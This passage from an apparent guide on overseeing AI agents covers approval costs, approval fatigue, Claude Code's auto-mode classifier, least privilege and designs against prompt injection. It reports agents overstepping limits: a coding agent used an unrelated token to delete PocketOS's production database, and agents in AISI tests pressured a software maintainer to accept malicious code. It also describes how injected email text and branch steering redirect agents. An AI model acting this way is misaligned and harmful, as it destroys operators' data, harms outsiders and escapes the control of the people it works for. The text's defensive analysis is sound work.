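Asking a person costs time, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents enough harm. Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *L* the loss if it is, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful action, and *c* the cost of asking. If the system acts without asking, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it asks, the operator pays *c*, and a harmful action still gets past the reviewer with probability 1 − *d*, so the expected cost is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Asking is cheaper when

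*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*.

Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, each harmful action causes a $10,000 loss, and each approval request costs $2 in reviewer time. A perfect reviewer prevents an expected loss of $10 per request, so asking for approval is worth the $2. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful actions prevents only $1.36 per request, so asking costs more than it saves. The reviewer has to catch at least 20% to justify the $2.

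At a catch rate of 13.6%, asking for approval would still save more than it costs if the possible loss were above about $14,700. For a possible loss of $1 million, the same poor reviewer prevents an average of $136 in losses per request. The operator could afford to spend $20 on each request, and a reviewer with ten minutes and the relevant records will probably catch more. This is the main argument for reserving approval for the actions with the largest possible losses.

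The rule has some limits. The cost of asking includes the delay and any good actions that the reviewer wrongly refuses. Operators rarely know *p* well, and if it were 1 in 100 in the first example, even the poor reviewer would prevent $13.60 in losses per request. An average is also the wrong guide for a loss that would bankrupt the shop. The shop should forbid such an action or make it impossible, even where asking isn't worthwhile under the rule. Asking also has to be better than the alternatives, including a delay that makes the action reversible or an automated check that costs a few cents.

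In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) trace this kind of reasoning to the computer scientist Eric Horvitz's work on expected utility, which covers single decisions. They extend it to long tasks, where an early mistake spoils every later step. If users check only at the end, they may have to search the whole record for the first mistake and have the agent redo everything after it. If they check every step, they might as well do the task themselves.

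The method works backwards from the last step. For each point the user has already verified, it compares the possible next checkpoints by the expected time to confirm the result and, if something is wrong, to find the first bad step, correct it and redo the rest. It therefore tends to place checks closer together where the agent is unreliable.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 48 people who supervised simulated agents with planted errors in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. The scheduled checks cut completion time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The method minimises time without accounting for how much damage an error does. It also assumes that a user who checks a step always judges it correctly (*d* = 1). In Zhou and colleagues' smaller, earlier study, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40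 trials.

### Approval fatigue

The chance that a reviewer catches a harmful action also depends on how many requests came before it. People who face many requests tend to stop reading what they approve, which is called *approval fatigue*. Turan simulated it with a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of requests and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. In the $10,000 example, a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests would drop to the break-even point by the 65th.

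With that capacity, the safest policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer, and 42% of the dangerous actions still got through. When the system sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. The failure rates are high because Turan chose hard cases, and the pattern follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, as Turan acknowledges. But if that assumption is roughly right, each request leaves the reviewer with less attention for later ones, so a request about a harmless action can make the system less safe.

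Fatigue also leads people to turn off approval requests. Zhong and colleagues found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of their 290 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt contained too little information for the user to decide. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code that file contains. Even a careful reviewer who is not tired is likely to miss the harm in such a request, so reducing the number of requests would not solve this problem on its own.

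Users who click "don't ask again" change the autonomy setting in the middle of a task, usually while thinking about the task rather than the setting. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, OpenAI's coding agent Codex asks to run a long command that changes one word in a file, and offers to stop asking about that editing command. The user sees only this small edit, but accepting the offer also approves later edits the user has not seen.

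### Approvals in Claude Code

The most detailed evidence on approvals comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's first post on *auto mode*, published by early April 2026, reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published on 7 August 2026, put the figure at 97%.

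A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading the prompts, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9%. Users' settings are better evidence of how they feel about the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. Among active users of the command-line version, 43% have a standing rule that lets the agent run a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which in practice allows almost any command. Another 5% explicitly allow every shell command.

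In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate AI model, the *classifier*, reviews actions in the user's place. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without this review. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and other riskier actions. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Since 14 August, auto mode has been the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans, unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise.

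To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier.

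| | Dangerous commands stopped, of 1,053 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 143 | 13.6% |
| Classifier | 937 | 89% |
| Classifier but not the tester | 800 | 76% |
| Tester but not the classifier | 6 | 0.6% |

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with the length of the session. In the $10,000 example, an early request would prevent a loss of $1.70 and a late one $0.50, so neither would be worth $2.

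The figures also show that a person adds little as a second check on everything the classifier lets through. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers stopped 6 of those, about 5%. Together they would have stopped 943, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

The study probably understates how careful some people are, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The commands were "clearly dangerous", which may have made them easier for the classifier to catch. In Anthropic's earlier test, the classifier did somewhat worse, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what an employee had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4%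 of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode included a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and the percentages don't apply to unflagged sessions.

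Anthropic was testing its own product throughout, and it has an interest in agents that run for longer without interruption. Outside companies took part in some of the work. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, supplied synthetic attacks, and the classifier's miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about the security of AI tools, asked for more independent confirmation of separate results in the same post, which concerned attacks hidden in outside text. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent stress test using deliberately ambiguous requests, found that auto mode let most of the unauthorised actions through.

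These results make a strong case against asking people to approve every command. Even if attentive users caught two or three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss most of them. It is less certain that the classifier's 89% would hold in other settings, because the same check would have stopped very few of one model's actions in the cybersecurity incidents.

### What to leave to people

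The case for automated review is that a classifier checks the thousandth command as thoroughly as the first and leaves people free for harder decisions. Anthropic also designed its classifier to resist persuasion by the agent. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. The transcript monitor in the cybersecurity incidents lacked this protection.

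A classifier can only infer what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good. Asking the user would directly settle whether they had agreed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

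Users seem to give plans more attention than single commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission requests. A plan is easier to judge because it describes the purpose of the work, and one plan usually covers many commands. However, users probably reject some plans because they prefer another approach, so the 39% rate is not evidence that they catch dangerous plans.

An agent may also depart from a plan after the user has approved it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. The harness should therefore enforce the approved plan. If a manager approves 40 recall refunds that total $3,200, the harness should pay exactly those 40 and ask the manager for approval if the agent requests another.

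Fewer approval requests will not be enough if reviewers cannot see what is wrong. Even early in a session, the testers in Anthropic's study missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a study of 36 people who oversaw agents at work. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence needed to expose a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.

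The request should therefore include the evidence the decision depends on. A prompt that only asks the manager to approve a $130 refund makes it easy to approve without checking. The prompt should also show the order, the customer's earlier refunds and the rule that the refund would break.

Mitchell and colleagues raise a deeper objection to automation, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less able they are to step in when it fails. If a classifier handles all the routine decisions, the manager may no longer know what a normal refund looks like. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add pauses and displays that help people regain an overview. They also want employers to rotate reviewers, train them to notice fatigue and help them keep their skills.

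The position paper draws on decades of research into older kinds of automation, and it is less clear how well these measures work with agents. The concern is reasonable, but answering hundreds of approval prompts a day does not keep anyone's judgement sharp either. The manager would probably learn more from handling a few refund cases from start to finish each week.

Another option is to let the agent work while a person watches and intervenes. In its February study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concluded that rules requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer.

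The rise in interruptions is weak evidence that people are watching for harm, because people most often interrupted to supply missing technical details or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Interruption also works only if the person has time to react. A manager can stop an agent halfway through a long report but may not have time to stop a refund that goes through in a second.

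For the shop, this evidence favours automated checks on ordinary refunds and a manager's approval for unusual or expensive ones. To measure how well that approval works, the shop can occasionally add a fake refund request with an obvious defect to the manager's queue, and block the payment if the manager approves it. The share of fake requests that the manager catches is an estimate of *d*.

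## Permissions and isolation

An approval step helps only if every refund has to pass through it. The shop's payment key works for any amount, so if a bug in the harness lets a $4,000 refund bypass the manager's queue, the refund still goes through. Only restrictions on the key, in the payment service or on the network can then limit the loss.

### Told, authorised and able

The refund assistant has instructions in its system prompt to refund up to $100 within 30 days. It is authorised to do whatever the shop has decided to allow, which can differ from the prompt if somebody wrote the prompt badly. Its permissions determine what it is able to do, and with this key it can refund any order in full.

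Security engineers often use "authorise" in a more technical sense. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines it as giving access to a principal, meaning the person or program held accountable in the system. By that definition, the shop authorised a $4,000 refund when it issued an unrestricted key, although nobody there had decided to allow one.

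If the largest order on file is $4,000, one wrong refund can cost the shop that much, even though it meant to risk only $100 on a refund that nobody reviews. The other $3,900 is at risk because the assistant is able to issue larger refunds than it is authorised to. A better system prompt makes a wrong refund less likely but does not reduce its maximum size. To limit the loss to $100, the payment service could reject any refund over $100 requested with the assistant's key, and the manager's queue could pay approved refunds with a separate key.

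Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources. They accept that training makes models propose fewer unauthorised actions, but want a check outside the model to make the final decision, because a model is not guaranteed to follow its instructions.

### Least privilege

*Least privilege* is the principle that every program and user should have only the access the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that it primarily "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error" (quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog, *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege*, 2005), so from the start it was a defence against mistakes as well as attackers.

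Surapani and colleagues apply least privilege to an agent's tools, the arguments of each call, the data returned and what the agent passes to helper agents. A refund assistant, for example, needs no tool for changing prices. Its lookup tool can leave out card numbers, and a helper agent that only writes the confirmation email needs no payment key.

Most organisations grant far more access than is needed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and another in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more access than they needed. The excess tends to persist because the accounts and workflows rarely use it, so it causes no visible trouble.

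That is less reassuring when the holder is an agent, which may try any access it finds. The same paper cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. On the ToolPrivBench benchmark, models did this more often after a temporary failure, according to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026). *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) proposes instructions and training that teach agents to retry at the same level of access before escalating. Such measures could make bad choices rarer, but they don't reduce the damage radius.

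### The confused deputy

A *confused deputy* is a program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler could write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same folder. The operating system checked the compiler's rights rather than the user's, so the compiler was able to overwrite the file.

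Hardy points out that the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong later, when somebody gave the compiler access to the folder. An agent can develop the same fault when an administrator adds a permission for a new feature.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a modern version, in which an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent that has access for everyone's salary. The same problem can occur when the requester means no harm. If a customer of the shop mistypes one digit of an order number, the refund assistant may show them a stranger's order. To prevent this, the harness should send the signed-in customer's identity with each lookup, and the order service should return only that customer's orders. The identity has to come from the login because the model can get it wrong.

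One agent can also act as another's confused deputy. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks the permission for an action and asks a second agent that has it to act instead. The second agent treats the request as a legitimate instruction. Models are prone to this because their training generally does not teach them to question the authority of whoever prompts them. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) warns that if the second agent has broad access, the possible damage is greater than its own task would justify.

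### One check at start-up

A system that checks access only when it starts will keep relying on that check after circumstances change. Surapani and colleagues point out that a call that is valid as the first step of a task may be invalid as the fiftieth, for instance because the user has changed the instructions. The alternative is *complete mediation*, in which the system checks every access at the moment of use.

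Withdrawing a permission takes some care. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that a withdrawal interrupt agents mid-task, and warns that helper agents may keep running after their supervisor has stopped. But Saltzer and Schroeder noted that withdrawing a permission immediately can severely disrupt the user. If the shop revokes the payment key halfway through issuing 40 refunds for a recalled product, someone has to work out which customers have already received their money.

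### Test and production

*Production* is the live system that customers use, and *staging* is a copy where developers test changes. The two are separate only if a mistake in staging cannot reach production, which requires staging to have its own credentials and data, and a network that blocks connections to the live system. A label or a sentence in a prompt does not create that separation, as the Claude evaluations with an open network showed.

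### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. PocketOS kept the database with Railway, a hosting company. The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, stressed that this was Anthropic's flagship model. The following steps combine Crane's account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, published the day after the deletion, with Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab.

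1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a mismatched credential.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of persistent storage. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a credential and found a Railway token in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. The token had account-wide scope, the broadest that Railway offers, so it also worked for deletions.
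5. The agent sent one deletion request to Railway's programming interface (API). Railway's dashboard would have held such a deletion for 48 hours, but the API carried it out at once and without confirmation. The volume contained the production database.
6. The volume's backups disappeared with it. The newest copy that PocketOS could find was three months old.

The deletion took nine seconds. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later the company still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored the three-month-old copy and helped its clients rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

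Railway then recovered the database. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026) quotes Crane's message of 27 April announcing the recovery and describes it as apparently complete. Abdelwahab explained that the old API route had also deleted the backup records, so the backups looked unavailable, and that Railway keeps off-site copies for disasters. He did not specify which copy Railway used. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and delayed the deletion of backups. It also promised to show more clearly what access each token grants.

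The two accounts disagree about whether Railway tokens could be restricted. Crane wrote that nobody could limit a token by operation, environment or resource, and that every token was in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab replied that tokens could be limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but that the process for creating them did not make this choice obvious.

Crane seems to have been wrong that tokens could not be limited by environment, but largely right that they could not be limited by operation. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes restrict where a token works, and the only way he mentions to set finer permissions is a sign-in route for other companies' apps. A token for changing PocketOS's live domains would presumably have needed access to the production environment, so even the narrowest one might have allowed the same deletion.

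### The faults and their owners

| Construction fault | Owner | Single change | Would it have stopped the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could read a file with a live token in it | PocketOS | Keep production tokens out of the agent's reach | Yes, unless the agent found another one |
| A token for domain changes could delete databases | Railway, which designed the tokens; PocketOS, which issued this one | A token that can only change domains | Yes |
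| A staging task could reach production | PocketOS, and Railway for an API that did not separate them | A separate account and network for staging | Yes |
| Nothing in the harness stopped the command | Cursor, and PocketOS for its settings | An enforced approval step for destructive commands | Only if the reviewer saw what the command would do |
| The API deleted at once | Railway | The dashboard's 48-hour delay | Yes |
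| One request removed the data and its backups | Railway, and PocketOS for having no recent copy elsewhere | A daily copy under different credentials | It would have cut the loss to about a day's data, but the outage would still have happened |

The delay is probably the best single repair. It works whichever token or program sends the request, customers don't have to do anything, and Crane noticed the deletion with almost all of the 48 hours left. But it only protects against deletion. The same token gave access to everything in the account, so it could also be used to leak data, which the delay would not prevent.

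The model also contributed to the loss, which would not have happened if it had asked before deleting. In the explanation Crane published, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That is plausible, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it afterwards in answer to his question. Abdelwahab makes the more useful point that people know staging and production mean different things even when an API treats them the same, but agents often don't know this.

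ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* quotes Darren Guccione, the head of Keeper Security, who called the incident "an access control failure enabled by unconstrained autonomy". His company sells access controls, but the table supports his view, since most of the repairs concern access and several would have worked even if the model had made the same mistake.

### Intended access, unintended use

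PocketOS did not know that its token could delete a database. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem in July 2026 with access it had granted on purpose.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of seven models on two simulated networks, where agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools and work under the conditions a skilled human attacker would have. It also switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

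No agent broke out of its virtual machine. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) distinguishes a *containment failure*, in which an agent defeats the controls around it, from an *authority failure*, in which it uses access it already has for something outside its task. The paper's example of a containment failure is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, and its example of an authority failure is the AISI incident. The PocketOS deletion was also an authority failure. Stronger virtual machines would not have prevented the AISI incident or the PocketOS deletion.

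Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, so the behaviour was less widespread than the count suggests. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The remaining five models took no such actions in 44 runs with the same open access. The numbers per model are small, but the choice of model seems to have mattered as well as the network. AISI (2026) has since examined model alignment failures as a contributing cause, but maintains that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

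AISI also identified faults of its own:

- Nobody had told the agents not to act against outsiders. AISI had previously not thought this necessary.
- In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within its scope. This does not explain everything, because some agents with correct instructions also went beyond the scope.
- AISI had judged open access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.
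- No monitoring watched the runs as they happened. The behaviour began on 25 July, and general security monitoring picked it up on 28 July. AISI then stopped every run within about an hour.

The open network also connected runs that should have been independent. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Separate virtual machines could not prevent this because they all had internet access.

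AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, it has since tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations, and has been able to resume most of its testing. Anthropic reports that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

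### Ways to narrow access

**Short-lived credentials.** An operator can run a service that issues a credential for one task and lets it expire soon afterwards. For an $80 refund, the credential might work for ten minutes, on one order, for up to $80. Bhushan recommends that the model never receive the credential. A gateway adds it to the request after checking the action, so it isn't on disk where an agent could find it. *Securing AI testing environments*, published by the Australian government in November 2026, also advises organisations that test AI agents to use short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards.

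Railway offers agents a connection of roughly this kind, with short-lived tokens, a fixed set of tools and access only to the projects the user selects. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong target, so Abdelwahab's claim that this connection makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

The main burden is deciding what each task needs. In OAuth, the usual standard for giving one program access to another, a permission such as "files.read" does not specify which documents the task concerns or when the task ends. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) finds that standards for communication between agents also rely on coarse permissions, while research proposals tie authority to single operations. Credentials can also expire before a long task finishes.

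**Per-call checks.** A guardrail compares each tool call with the policy, the user's rights and the current state of the task. For the shop, it should get the purchase date and the amount already refunded from the order database, not from the model, because otherwise the check would depend on the model it is meant to control. Surapani and colleagues find that the big cloud providers' access controls can limit which tools an agent calls but do not check whether a particular call fits the user's task.

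These checks add delay and sometimes block legitimate work. They can also miss harm that arises from a combination of calls. For example, an agent may have permission to read a confidential file and to send email, and a leak occurs only when it emails what it read. For Surapani and colleagues, limiting such combinations is one of the main unsolved problems.

**Network allow lists.** A network allow list blocks every connection except those it names. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, under which access is denied unless explicitly granted. An allow list could have let AISI's agents download their tools while blocking most of the internet. But some sites that host tools also let users post messages and propose code, so the list may have to distinguish reading from writing. An allow list also makes a test less realistic and needs updating whenever a task requires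 a new site.

**Separate backups.** A backup protects against a mistaken deletion only if the credential that can delete the data cannot also delete the backup. The operator has to pay for the storage and practise restoring the data. Anything entered since the last backup is still lost.

**Delayed deletion** marks data as deleted but keeps it for a fixed period, so a person can restore anything deleted by mistake. A tool can offer a similar undo for other actions. The operator has to store the data for longer, and a customer who wants personal data erased has to wait. The delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake before the period ends.

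### The pressure to widen access again

Restrictions cause visible trouble almost at once, while excess access may cause none for years. Even a low rate of wrongly blocked calls adds up over a long task. Claude Code's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary tool calls. If a per-call check had the same rate and its errors were independent, it would interrupt about 18% of tasks with 50 calls (1 − 0.996⁵⁰). A developer with a deadline may then replace a narrow credential with a broad one, and nobody has a reason to change it back.

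Surapani and colleagues warn that heavy controls also push people towards *shadow agents*, which use shared or personal credentials and appear in no inventory. The organisation then has less control than it would with a looser official system. They suggest making the approved route easier than the unofficial one, with quick registration and narrow credentials issued automatically.

An operator can also record every blocked call and review the list weekly. If the shop's payment service keeps blocking legitimate refunds of $105 because shipping costs put them over the refund limit, the shop can raise that one limit to $110.

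## Architectures that let outside text direct actions

Suppose the shop also connects the refund assistant to its support inbox, so anyone who knows the address can send text to the model. An email about a leaking kettle may also contain an instruction to do something the shop never asked for. If the assistant obeys, an outsider's text has worked as an instruction, which is called a *prompt injection*.

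Outside text, such as an email or a tool result, can direct an agent's actions because the harness joins it with the system prompt into a single sequence. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, writes that models cannot reliably judge an instruction's importance by where it came from. He named the problem prompt injection after SQL injection, in which text that somebody types into a web form runs as a database command. Programs can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that language models have no such separation, and that persistent attackers have got past attempts to mark the boundary inside the prompt.

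The shop can't simply tell the model to ignore requests in emails, because customers email to ask for refunds. A customer is allowed to ask for a refund, but not to set the amount, change the policy or interfere with other people's orders. The fault can cause harm even without an attacker. If a customer forwards a courier's message that ends "please cancel the remaining deliveries", the assistant might cancel them.

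How often these attacks succeed depends partly on the model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Some attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants saw more of the agent's conversation than a real attacker usually would, which raises the rates, but most scenarios counted an attack as successful only if the agent's reply also concealed it, which lowers them. An outsider can also send more than one email, and at 0.5% per attempt, 139 independent attempts give an even chance of at least one success.

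How much damage follows depends on the architecture. Take three versions of the inbox assistant, with the same model and the same hostile email:

- The assistant only summarises emails for a clerk. At worst, the clerk reads a misleading summary.
- It can refund the sender's own orders, up to $100 in total. At worst, the shop loses $100.
- It can look up any order and write to any address. At worst, a stranger receives every customer's records.

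### Two rules for combining capabilities

Willison's rule for preventing the last version is to avoid giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate outward together. He calls this combination the *lethal trifecta*. Besides email, data can leave through a web request, an image that loads from an outside server or a link that the user clicks.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea from theft to other actions. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. If an agent needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to validate what it does.

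Both rules misjudge some systems:

| System | Willison's rule | Rule of Two | Worst result of a hostile text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a customer's email, looks up only that customer's orders, replies only to that customer | Forbids | Requires supervision | The customer sees their own data |
| Reads a customer's email, looks up the order, moves the email to a queue | Allows | Requires supervision | The email waits in the wrong queue |
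| Reads customers' emails and can cancel any order, but sends nothing | Allows | Requires supervision | Strangers' orders disappear |
| Reads public reviews and posts answers on product pages, with no customer data | Allows | Allows | Buyers read that a recalled kettle is safe |

The system in the top row is harmless only because the order service and the harness restrict what it can fetch and where it can write. Willison's rule still forbids it because it has all three capabilities. Meta's rule takes some restrictions into account, so an agent that can send emails only to trusted recipients satisfies it. But the shop can't treat the customer as a trusted recipient, because the customer wrote the untrusted email, so the system still needs supervision. Willison's rule allows the order-cancelling system because the rule concerns stolen data, and no data leaves the shop. The last row is a version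 of Willison's objection to Meta's rule in *New prompt injection papers*, that untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm without any private data. The shop could avoid that result by classing its product pages as a sensitive system, but then the verdict depends on how someone chooses to apply the categories.

Meta presents the rule as a way to avoid the worst consequences of prompt injection, and says it does not cover an agent's own mistakes. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database would have satisfied both rules if it had read only trusted text. Still, anyone can check a list of tools against the rules in a few minutes, before the developers write any code.

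When a system breaks Willison's rule, he usually recommends cutting the outward channel, because that reduces usefulness the least. In *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, he welcomed OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT in June 2026 because it limits outgoing network requests with fixed rules that no model can override. An injected instruction can still distort an answer. OpenAI's head of security says the lost functions are worth giving up mainly for people at elevated risk.

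### Separating the plan from the email

The refund assistant has to read emails, consult orders and pay money, so the shop cannot drop any of Meta's three properties, but it can limit what the email influences. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a consequential action. They describe six patterns that approach this to different degrees, all of which leave the agent unable to carry out arbitrary tasks.

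In one pattern, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside text. For a refund request, the list might be to find the order number in the email, look up the order, refund it if the policy allows, and send a confirmation. The harness runs only those calls, so the email cannot add one that changes somebody's delivery address. The email can still change the values those calls use, such as the order number. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to searching for and moving files. An injection could still make it move sensitive files to a public drive.

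In the *dual LLM* pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model plans and calls tools without seeing the email, and a quarantined model with no tools reads it. The quarantined model's answer, the order number, goes into a variable. Ordinary software inserts the value when a tool runs, so the privileged model can use the number without reading it. The shop can also keep injected instructions out of the answer by rejecting anything that isn't an eight-digit number.

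CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, adds a record of where each value came from. Following the description by Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, it would handle a refund like this:

1. The privileged model receives the shop's instruction without the email, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program. At the step that needs the email, it calls the quarantined model, which returns the order number and the amount the customer wants.
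3. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with who may read it, and keeps track of which values depend on which.
4. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the tool, the arguments and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

The shop's policy could require the refund amount to come from the order database. If the email's sender demands $900 for an $80 kettle and the program passes that figure on, its tag shows that it came from the email, and the interpreter blocks the call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that if a restricted network permits email, an injected instruction can still send out sensitive data in a plausible message, but a check on the data's origin can stop it.

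CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, so a faulty plan may run for a long time before the interpreter blocks a step. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it starts. This check could reject a plan that pays before looking up the order, and return the offending sequence so the model can repair it. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

Untrusted text can still affect which of a plan's existing branches an agent follows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this *branch steering*. The paper's agent works by looking at a screen, and its plans include closing any cookie notice. It therefore clicks an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice, and the click takes it to the attacker's site. Branches can also leak information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a program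 that uses tags to track values but not branches. An injected answer can make the branch taken depend on a private note, so an outsider who sees the resulting action learns one fact about the note.

A simpler design may be enough for a customer-service assistant. For a furniture retailer's chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest matching each message against a list of permitted requests and running the matching one. If a model writes the reply, the harness first removes the customer's message from the model's input, so the message cannot influence the wording. However, the chatbot refuses legitimate requests that its developers did not foresee.

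### Security and task completion

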